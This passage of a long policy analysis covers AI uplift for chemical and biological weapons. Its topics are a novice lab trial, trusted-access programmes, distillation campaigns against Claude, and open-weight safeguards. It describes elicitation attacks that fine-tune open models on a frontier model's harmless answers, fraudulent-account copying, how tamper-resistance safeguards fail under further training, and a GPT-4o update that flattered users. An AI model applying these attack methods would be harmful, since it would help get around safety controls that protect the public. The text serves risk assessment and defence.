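In its next *Risk Report*, published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The company had discovered that its biological classifiers had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The failure lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges.

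Anthropic used a model to search the exchanges for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Nearly all came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the lapse was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but that similar problems it didn't know about were now more likely.

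So the rating changed because confidence in the safeguards fell, and the change is little evidence of whether chemical weapons have become easier to make. The same report separately raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and that change received most of the press coverage.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a long commentary on the August document, gives the current biological rating as "low, but not negligible". Mowshowitz accepts this rating as reasonable for now and agrees that chemical attacks are a much smaller threat than a pandemic, but points out that the August document does not strictly define "very low", "low" or "medium", so the choice between them is partly subjective.

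The August report is more specific about novel weapons, which Anthropic treats separately because they would probably require a well-resourced programme. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a 1% to 10% chance that a given group would try to develop one, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone would then release the weapon. Multiplying these estimates gives a combined chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group.

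The two results differ by a factor of 400, and Mowshowitz argues that several of the inputs are too low. An estimate for a small group making a known chemical weapon would need the same kinds of figures. The January study is relevant to only one of them, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and gives no number for it.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers.

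The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, chose their own supplies from an inventory, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had submitted them.

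The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| Outcome | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Four people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. Of the three differences, only the one in the last row is statistically significant. That comparison excludes people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the researchers tested several outcomes, so it is weaker evidence than a clear result on the main question would have been.

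Too few people in either group succeeded for the null result to establish that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the improvement.

The participants' partial progress suggests that AI did help somewhat. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached that step, and the AI group grew cells successfully about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is best treated as a hint. It does make it unlikely that mid-2025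 models had a very large effect on such beginners.

The models often made mistakes where beginners most needed correct answers. In the DNA task, they frequently proposed incorrect sequences and supplies. Participants with AI requested their first materials sooner than those without it, but were about as likely to request the correct ones. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group came to see the models as less useful during the trial.

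The effect of AI looks much bigger when people only have to answer questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times the accuracy, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high. The two studies used different tasks and people, so the contrast doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the difficulty of laboratory work. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a gain on written tasks means an equal gain in the laboratory.

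Participants in the laboratory trial had unrestricted access to Claude 4 Opus and other models, all much more capable than the Llama model that Kaunismaa and colleagues fine-tuned in the January study. If those models gave beginners only modest help, a weaker model would probably not transform what beginners could do in similar work.

That inference applies only to "similar work". Growing cells and assembling DNA require different skills from chemical synthesis, and nobody knows whether a chemistry trial would have found more uplift or less. The volunteers also had only four hours of training in using AI, while an attacker might spend months learning to get good answers, or might already be a chemist. But participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so in that respect the trial was easier than a real attempt.

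Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate, and current models are also several generations newer than the ones they tested. A repeat with current models might find that more beginners finish the core tasks, but it would need more participants or easier tasks to measure the difference well.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Much of the disagreement about AI and weapons concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions don't fully convey. An experienced cook can feel when dough needs more water, but a recipe that describes the right texture doesn't give a beginner that ability. If making a weapon depends heavily on such skill, better written instructions remove only a small part of the difficulty.

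The trial offers some support for this view. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learned techniques such as keeping samples sterile more easily from videos than from text. Few participants completed the hardest tasks, even with models that outperform experts on written biology tests. But wrong answers from the models caused some of those failures, which a more accurate model could prevent without conveying any tacit knowledge.

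In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reject the emphasis on tacit knowledge. They argue that language models can put into words what a motivated person needs to succeed at a technical project. They conclude that models released in 2024 could already guide such a person towards a biological weapon, and that safety assessments relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security.

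Their argument deserves attention because people can cite tacit knowledge to dismiss any result based on written answers. Experts may also overestimate how hard their own skills are to learn. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be difficult without a mentor, yet more than half of the people without AI managed it. A model that answers follow-up questions and interprets photographs may convey more than a printed protocol.

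But Brent and McKelvey base their conclusion on past cases and conversations with models, so they don't measure how often an ordinary person would succeed with the models' guidance. Past successes are also a biased sample, because people who tried and failed are less likely to become case studies. The trial is better evidence about typical beginners. Brent and McKelvey's argument applies more to rare, determined people, whom a trial with paid volunteers could easily miss.

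These two positions therefore conflict less than they seem to. Most beginners could fail while a few unusually capable people succeed, and a few may be enough when the goal is a weapon. Mowshowitz makes the related point that a single good answer could matter greatly to an attacker who lacks only one or two pieces of knowledge, even if it would be useless to nearly everyone else.

Researchers could test much of this by giving beginners and trained chemists the same difficult but harmless synthesis and randomly assigning them the internet alone, an open-weight model, or the same model fine-tuned on a frontier model's answers. Measuring the products would show whether the gain in written scores leads to better laboratory results, and for whom. The experiment would not test how people handle the secrecy, personal danger and search for materials involved in making a weapon.

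### Barriers outside AI

The main international barrier is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It prohibits its 193 member states from developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons, and requires them to criminalize the same acts by people under their jurisdiction. The ban covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, not just those on a fixed list, so using AI gives an attacker no legal loophole.

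The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. It inspects industrial sites, checks governments' declarations and investigates alleged attacks. In 2023 it confirmed that member states had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Governments also license exports of sensitive chemicals and equipment, and many require companies to report suspicious orders. These controls work the same way whether a buyer's instructions came from a textbook or an AI model.

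The OPCW treats AI as both a risk to the Convention and a possible aid to enforcing it. This is sensible, since software that helps chemists plan a synthesis may also help inspectors recognise signs of a forbidden one. The OPCW held a conference on the subject in Morocco in October 2024, and has since asked a working group of scientific advisers to study AI in more depth. But its inspectors oversee chemicals and the places that handle them, and they have no comparable authority over model weights on somebody's computer.

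The Convention has not stopped every attack. Erath (2026), in *Time To Fund the OPCW*, writes that chemical weapons have killed thousands of people since 1993 and injured many times more. States with their own weapons programmes can cause such harm without help from AI. Those deaths are a reason to take chemical weapons seriously, but they are not evidence that a small group with a chatbot could match a state.

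Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, argue that nightmare scenarios distort policy on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that officials confuse what could happen with what is likely to happen. This criticism applies to the January study if readers treat a higher score as a forecast of an attack. But rare events are hard to rule out from a short record, and some people do try to misuse AI tools. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted.

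The physical barriers also need money and staff, and governments can let them weaken while AI improves. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, reports that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. This work matters because someone who gets hold of an existing weapon doesn't need a model to explain how to make one.

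## How closed-model providers can check users and detect copying

Safeguards that judge one answer at a time can't stop an attack made of harmless answers, so Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that frontier developers also consider who is asking. A developer could vet people before giving them advanced scientific help, or adopt "Know Your Customer" policies. The phrase comes from banking, where the law requires banks to confirm their customers' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. Kaunismaa and colleagues give the idea only a sentence, admit that it is imperfect and did not test it. But by late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were doing versions of both, mostly because of worries about biology and about competitors copying their models.

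### Trusted access in 2026

In a trusted access programme, users apply, the developer checks their identity and purpose, and those who pass get abilities that the developer withholds from the public version. OpenAI has two such programmes for biology. The first, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, lets vetted organisations use OpenAI's main models for legitimate life sciences work. Applicants must give extra information about their organisation and what they plan to do.

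The second controls GPT-Rosalind, a model that OpenAI fine-tuned for biochemistry, genomics and protein engineering. The vetted customers at launch included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says that an organisation needs a business agreement before it can apply, and that only approved users can use the model, in the products their approval covers. Laboratories at US universities apply by a separate route with its own checks. OpenAI also pays for some developers of public health defences to use the model, as it announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

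Anthropic's programme is at an earlier stage. In *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic says it is working with the US government to give life scientists access to its Mythos-class models, which it does not offer to the general public. It says it has enrolled the first participants. For now, other biology and chemistry researchers have to use its less capable Opus-class models.

In the same announcement, Anthropic offers 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. These don't unlock any restricted abilities, but the sign-up process is one way for a developer to verify many people with few checks. The head of a laboratory at an academic or nonprofit institution is checked and can then add the laboratory's other researchers, so Anthropic has to rely on the head's judgement about them.

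Checking users once is not enough, because a person's work can change and someone else can take over an account. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic argues that safe access also depends on ongoing information about accounts and institutions, and on keeping enough data to identify misuse. When its systems detect signs of abuse, Anthropic can require users to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail.

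None of these programmes would reliably stop the attack in the January study. OpenAI's cover biology. Anthropic's restrictions also cover chemistry, but only on its strongest models. The Opus-class models that remain available are several generations newer than those that supplied the study's training answers. To block the attack by vetting alone, a developer would have to vet people who ask harmless chemistry questions, most of whom are students, teachers and working chemists.

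### Five biology cases

In Anthropic's September report, the strongest argument for vetting users comes from five cases in which scientists used Claude for dual-use biology, research that could help either medicine or weapons. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of this kind. It did not identify the scientists or their institutions, and does not claim that any of them intended harm.

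Two cases concerned research on changing viruses in ways that might make them more dangerous. In the first, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. Anthropic investigated further, partly because the applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator of the service the scientists were using regained access within days. In the second, the classifiers limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which mainly helped with data analysis and study design.

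The classifiers intervened much less in the other three cases. In one, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application about how certain viruses evade the immune system. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help somebody strengthen one. The other two involved redesigning toxins, largely for medical purposes. Anthropic says its classifier mostly allowed this work by design, because the classifier is meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these users were experts studying new molecules.

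Anthropic concludes that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in such technical work, so a classifier can't block harmful uses without also blocking beneficial ones. It therefore considers trusted access the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities.

The cases support the first conclusion better than the second. All five involved working scientists, so a check on their profession would have confirmed that they were scientists. In the two toxin cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for using Claude from places where it doesn't offer the service, not for the research. A vetting programme would probably have rejected these users because of their country or institution, which are easier to establish than intent but distinct from it.

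Even an honest application can mislead the developer if the applicant doesn't know the work's real purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Vetting still has some value when the developer can't know a user's intent. A verified user can be identified and could lose their job for misusing the model, and the developer can compare the user's questions with the project described in the application.

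Anthropic selected the five cases from about 35 research efforts it found when it searched 30 days of activity associated with the institutions of adversarial states. Most of the 35 were ordinary civilian science. Anthropic presents the five cases as evidence that such institutions want American models for dual-use work, not that an attack is imminent.

Intent is even harder to judge in an elicitation attack, because the questions come without a grant application or other project description for a reviewer to assess.

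### What checks cost honest users

Vetting is easiest for people with a large employer. A drug company's compliance staff can complete the forms for hundreds of researchers, but a two-person laboratory has to do it alone, and a student may have no institution willing to apply. OpenAI's academic route to GPT-Rosalind is open only to US universities. Anthropic's discounted plan excludes small commercial laboratories and any student whose supervisor doesn't sign up. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, whose users are often the least able to handle paperwork.

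A developer can ask fewer users for identification by checking only those whose activity looks unusual. Suppose a million people ask a model about chemistry and ten of them are collecting answers for an attack. A detector that flags nine of the ten and 0.1% of everybody else will flag about 1,000 honest users. Banning them all would be hard to defend, but asking them for identification is much less intrusive than asking all million users.

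The developer would then have to tell nine attackers from about 1,000 honest users, and a valid passport doesn't show who is an attacker. Checking identities would deter people who are afraid of being named, and give investigators a lead if a model trained on the answers were later found. It wouldn't stop an attacker with a clean record and a plausible reason to ask.

Looking for suspicious patterns also reduces users' privacy, because the developer has to keep records of what people ask, which may include a scientist's unpublished results or a company's trade secrets. In Anthropic's own cases, its investigators describe research plans, draft applications and progress reports in some detail. Anthropic regards this visibility as a benefit because it could give governments early warning of dangerous research, and it shared some of its findings with the authorities.

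That may be justified when the research could lead to a pandemic. But the records would also include the work of many people who have done nothing wrong, and they can fairly ask who reads it, how long the developer keeps it and what would lead the developer to pass it to a government. The programme would be easier to accept if the developer published its answers rather than relying on its own discretion.

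### Finding copying in patterns of use

Developers can also look for signs that someone is collecting answers, regardless of who that person claims to be. Anthropic's February 2026 announcement gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such prompt is unremarkable, but the purpose becomes clear when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all seeking the same narrow ability. Anthropic looks for heavy use concentrated in a few areas, repetitive prompts, and content that closely matches what a developer would want for training.

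Providers can find some signs of copying by comparing accounts, without reading their conversations. In the campaign that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese company DeepSeek, accounts shared payment methods and behaved identically at coordinated times, which a reviewer reading any one conversation would have missed.

Grouping the accounts suggests that somebody is copying the model, but identifying the company responsible takes more evidence. Anthropic says it compared network addresses and the technical data attached to requests, and sometimes had confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. For Moonshot, the data matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, the timing of the activity matched the company's public product plans, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

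Anthropic has published counts for several campaigns. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported the April to June figure, which comes from a letter to US senators. The other figures come from Anthropic's February and September publications.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | Announced in February | Over 16 million |
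| Alibaba | April to June | Nearly 29 million |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The February total came from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. In June, Anthropic attributed about 25,000 accounts to Alibaba.

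The two Alibaba counts overlap, so they can't be added. At least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges were missing from the June figure, either because Alibaba sent them later or because Anthropic had not yet traced them to Alibaba. The table therefore can't show how much of the increase came from more copying rather than better detection, or how much copying Anthropic missed.

The copying campaigns continued after Anthropic detected them. It publicly accused Moonshot and DeepSeek in February and counted far more exchanges from both that summer. Anthropic now tries to act against a whole organisation at once instead of banning accounts one by one, and it has built classifiers to detect copying attempts. It also shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. Summaries would do little against the attack in the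 January study, which used ordinary finished answers.

One company's defences may also just move the copying to other models. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities after safeguards interfered, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. Anthropic says it shares warning signs with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. This may help, but protection still depends on the least careful developer whose model is good enough to copy.

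### The replies, and Anthropic's motives

Babu's *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the February accusations. In June, the state newspaper Global Times reported in Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026) that Alibaba had not answered its request for comment either. The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to hold China back. Anthropic later accused SenseTime of training on purchased conversations with Claude.

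In July, after American officials threatened sanctions, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce dismissed the distillation accusations as lacking evidence and legal basis in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It pointed to the short interval between American and Chinese releases as a sign of real Chinese ability, and said that many American companies distil Chinese models too. In September, the ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique and promised to retaliate against any sanctions, as Chen and Li reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

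Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and often legitimate, but it accuses these companies of using fraudulent accounts to copy a model without permission. The ministry's defence of distillation doesn't address that accusation.

Other American sources support the accusations to some extent. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying. But these sources may not be fully independent. OpenAI and Anthropic strongly promoted the agencies' investigation,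 according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026).

Anthropic has a lot to gain from accusing competitors of copying its models. Copying helps them catch up cheaply, and Anthropic argued in February that the copying campaigns strengthen the case for US limits on chip exports to China, since copying on this scale also takes advanced chips. An intellectual property adviser told Caixin Global that American companies were lobbying instead of suing because neither US nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. They also don't have to prove their claims in court when they lobby.

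Critics accuse Anthropic of a double standard. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, describes a sceptical public reaction and notes that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who alleged that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries to train its models. The lawsuit makes it awkward for Anthropic to defend intellectual property, but it has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place.

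Some people on the other side of the dispute have commercial interests too. In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter urging officials not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised copying. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and the model-sharing company Hugging Face also signed it. Nvidia sells chips to companies that train models, and Meta released an open-weight model in August that it had trained partly by distillation. The letter's distinction is still a good one, because a rule that treated all distillation as theft would restrict a lot of normal research without making a weapons attack much harder.

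### How much does copying help?

Nathan Lambert, who has helped build the open Olmo models, examined the February accusations in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects. He thinks the benefit of distillation is real but uneven. A company that lacks its own training process for some ability can improve very quickly by copying a model that has it. But copied answers can also make a student model worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand, and using them well is a research problem.

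Lambert judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. Moonshot and MiniMax had collected far more, which Lambert estimated at 150 to 400 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens in each exchange. One stage of training for Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of similar material. Moonshot and MiniMax's data could noticeably improve a model, but Lambert did not think it was crucial to the Chinese companies' progress. The best models now also need large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace those attempts.

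Lambert wrote this in February, and later figures weaken part of the argument. In two weeks of July, DeepSeek alone reached about 80 times its earlier total. At the length Lambert assumes per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. These numbers make it harder to call the copying minor. But volume is a poor measure of benefit, as Lambert points out, and the argument about reinforcement learning still applies.

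Lambert also thinks completely preventing copying is almost impossible while companies sell open access to their models. A developer could offer its best model only inside its own products, where it has more control, but it would lose business from everyone who builds software with the model. Lambert expects no leading company to accept that loss soon.

### Would the same detection catch an elicitation attack?

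The companies accused in these campaigns are large and have research teams. They collected millions of exchanges, mainly to improve general-use products with skills such as coding and reasoning. The attacker in the January study's scenario, by contrast, could be one person who wants a single dangerous ability and would need far fewer exchanges to cover that one subject.

Lambert's doubts about the value of copying apply less to this attacker, because they concern whether copying explains the progress of companies that already train strong models. The attacker has no training process and wants to improve an existing model in one narrow subject, which is closer to the case where Lambert expects copying to help most.

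It is unknown whether detection built to catch the companies would find this person. A smaller collection gives the developer less to notice, and the person may not have a network of accounts to connect. But a long series of similar questions about one branch of chemistry is unusual, and an individual may be less careful than a company. False alarms may be the harder problem, because a teacher preparing exercises or a startup building a study aid could produce much the same pattern.

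A company that copies a frontier model for ordinary commercial reasons may publish the weights of its own model, and people who want to misuse it would then get the copied abilities without collecting any answers themselves. If Anthropic is right that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities even when the exchanges barely mention dangerous subjects, detecting large commercial campaigns would also help prevent misuse by individuals.

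Developers could test their detection without publishing anything useful to an attacker. A small authorised team could collect harmless chemistry answers from a commercial model without telling the staff responsible for detection. The developer would learn whether the staff noticed, how long it took them and how many honest users the same checks flagged. It could then share the results privately with other developers and governments.

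## What developers of open-weight models can do, and what the law asks of them

A frontier developer that discovers misuse can close an account, tighten a classifier or withdraw the model. Developers of open-weight models give up these options when they publish the weights, so they have to take almost all their measures against elicitation attacks before release.

### Why release is final

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two of OpenAI's releases. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not have done that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can remove a model, which makes it harder to find, but existing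 copies still work and people can share them. A developer can publish a classifier alongside the weights, but users can leave it switched off.

A safety test on release day can also underestimate the risk, because the training material available to attackers improves while the weights stay the same. In the January study, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on Claude 4 Opus's answers instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's raised the share of the gap it closed from 39% to 71%. Meta released Llama 3.3 70B in December 2024, about five months before Claude 4 Opus came out, so nobody could have measured the larger gain on release day.

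Suppose Llama scored 1.0 before the attack, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.0, and Meta had decided that a score of 2.0 was too dangerous to release. A test in December 2024 would have given about 1.8, so Llama would have passed. By the following summer, the same weights could have reached 2.4.

Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that open-weight developers test for uplift before release and allow for later improvements in frontier models. They concede that this is imperfect and don't say how big the allowance should be. Training on openly dangerous answers instead of harmless ones may not reveal the worst case, because in the study Claude 3.5 Sonnet's dangerous answers helped less than Claude 4 Opus's harmless ones. A company with a stronger unreleased model could use that model's answers to preview what attackers will soon be able to collect, but other developers would have to guess.

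### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model never learned a dangerous fact, later training can't draw it out. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea in biology by training small language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text relevant to biological threats removed. A keyword search flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a classifier then restored some of the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The stricter version, without the classifier, removed between 8% and 9.4% of documents, depending on the stage of training, and many of these were harmless.

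O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect safely by using questions that experts had written as harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of the test, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then trained the models further on text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best earlier safeguards.

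O'Brien and colleagues caution that this is still not much in absolute terms, because an attacker who can train a model briefly can usually train it for longer. They think the bigger obstacle may be getting good training material. The stand-in questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and producing a dangerous set would take rarer expertise.

An elicitation attack could remove the need to hire experts, because a frontier model writes the training material. If that model's harmless answers could make up for what the filter removed, the cost of hiring experts would no longer protect the filtered model.

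Filtering also doesn't help when the dangerous information is in the prompt. Filtered models did well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. Someone who already has a dangerous document could therefore ask a filtered model to explain it, and a model connected to the web might find such a document itself. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up, largely prevented models from using the supplied passage. But no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the passage.

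Other developers have had weaker results from less thorough filtering. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous text and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology data sets. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had trained on the full biology data. The two did about equally well in biology, so halving the data had no substantial effect. This is to be expected if most facts appear in many documents. If ten documents contain a fact and each has an even chance of removal, the chance that all ten are removed is about one in a thousand.

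Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. The model missed twice as many points as it had before the removal, but it lost only about a sixth of its gain over its predecessor.

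A model that writes and repairs software well has already learned much of what hacking requires. Casper and colleagues say it remains unclear whether filtering can limit dangerous abilities so closely tied to useful ones. They also conclude from existing studies that removing a whole field of science gives more durable protection than removing a niche topic. Chemical weapons are a niche within chemistry, so a narrow filter would leave in place the ordinary chemistry that an elicitation attack builds on, while a broad one would make the model much less useful to chemists.

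O'Brien and colleagues tested later training on harmless text, but only on general encyclopedia articles. The filtered models did not learn the biology that had been filtered out. This is encouraging, though text on distant subjects also had relatively little effect in the January study. Nobody appears to have trained a filtered model on a frontier model's harmless answers about a neighbouring science. Casper and colleagues list the broader question of whether models can learn dangerous abilities from harmless data as an open problem.

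The answer probably depends on how the attack works. Filtering should weaken it a great deal if it mostly draws out what a model already knows, but a filtered model may be able to catch up if the attack teaches new chemistry. O'Brien and colleagues have published their models, so another group could train a filtered and an unfiltered one on the same harmless biology answers and compare them on the stand-in questions. This would be a fairly safe way to study both the defence and how the attack works. But these models have only 6.9 billion weights, about a tenth as many as the largest ones in the January study, and multiple-choice questions test knowledge of facts better than the ability to write a procedure.

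### Testing a modified copy before release

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues trained private copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend more than a million dollars on computing.

Developers have to test a modified copy of a model because refusals can hide what the release version is able to do. On one biology test, the version OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it refused to answer, but a modified copy outscored human experts.

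On OpenAI's own tests, the modified model was generally weaker than o3, then a leading closed model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. But in tests with SecureBio, an outside non-profit, the modified model roughly matched o3 and scored about three to five points above DeepSeek's open-weight R1. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open-weight models but would not substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

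The exercise is a good model for other developers, but it doesn't answer the question raised by the January study. The reported weapons-related tests covered biology, not chemistry. Wallace and colleagues recognise that training in general science could produce dangerous capabilities as a by-product, but they trained on a mix of harmless and sensitive material, so their results don't show what harmless material would do by itself. They also could not test the model with answers from frontier models that did not yet exist.

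Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a more limited test of an open-weight programming model. Meta compared the model with three other open-weight models and found it at or below their level on chemical and biological tests. Meta concluded that the model added no frontier risk beyond what was already available, and released it. Meta did not test a maliciously fine-tuned copy because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, but it says it intends to explore such tests.

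That assumption excludes elicitation attacks from consideration. It is also doubtful, since one expert can share a modified copy with any number of beginners. Meta's approach may still be typical of the industry. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing maliciously fine-tuned copies before release.

Both companies judged their models partly by what people could already download. This is reasonable for a single release, because one more model of the same ability gives an attacker little. But if each developer may go slightly beyond the best existing model, the permitted level of ability keeps rising. Ten releases that each add three points to a test score add thirty points, though no developer would have considered its own contribution significant. A fixed limit, such as OpenAI's "High" level, doesn't rise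 with each release.

### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Developers can also try to build protection into the weights. Some methods train a finished model to "unlearn" its knowledge of a dangerous subject. Others simulate an attacker's attempts to restore that knowledge and train the model to resist them.

The inventors of these safeguards often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. The methods do much worse when other researchers attack them, partly because a method trained against a few kinds of attack may fail against others. Casper and colleagues found that in such tests even the best safeguards held for only several hundred steps of harmful training, and that those lasting longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. They add that enough further training can defeat any safeguard, so the practical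 aim is to make removing it burdensome.

When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on encyclopedia articles, the safeguards they had added after the initial training quickly stopped working, so an ordinary user could disable such a safeguard by accident. No published test of these safeguards, or of filtering, seems to have used harmless answers from a science close to the dangerous one, but a safeguard that fails after training on unrelated text is unlikely to do better after training on those answers.

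A sturdier safeguard would present developers with the same dilemma as a classifier. People download open-weight models largely to train them further. If a drug company and an attacker train the same model on the same chemistry answers, the weights change in the same way, so a safeguard that stopped the attacker would also stop the company.

Some researchers have proposed giving models false beliefs about hazardous procedures instead of removing the subject. Casper and colleagues report that these beliefs don't yet generalise reliably and can affect the model's other beliefs. In chemistry, a false belief about a reaction could endanger an honest user, and later training on correct chemistry might undo the false belief.

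### What European law requires

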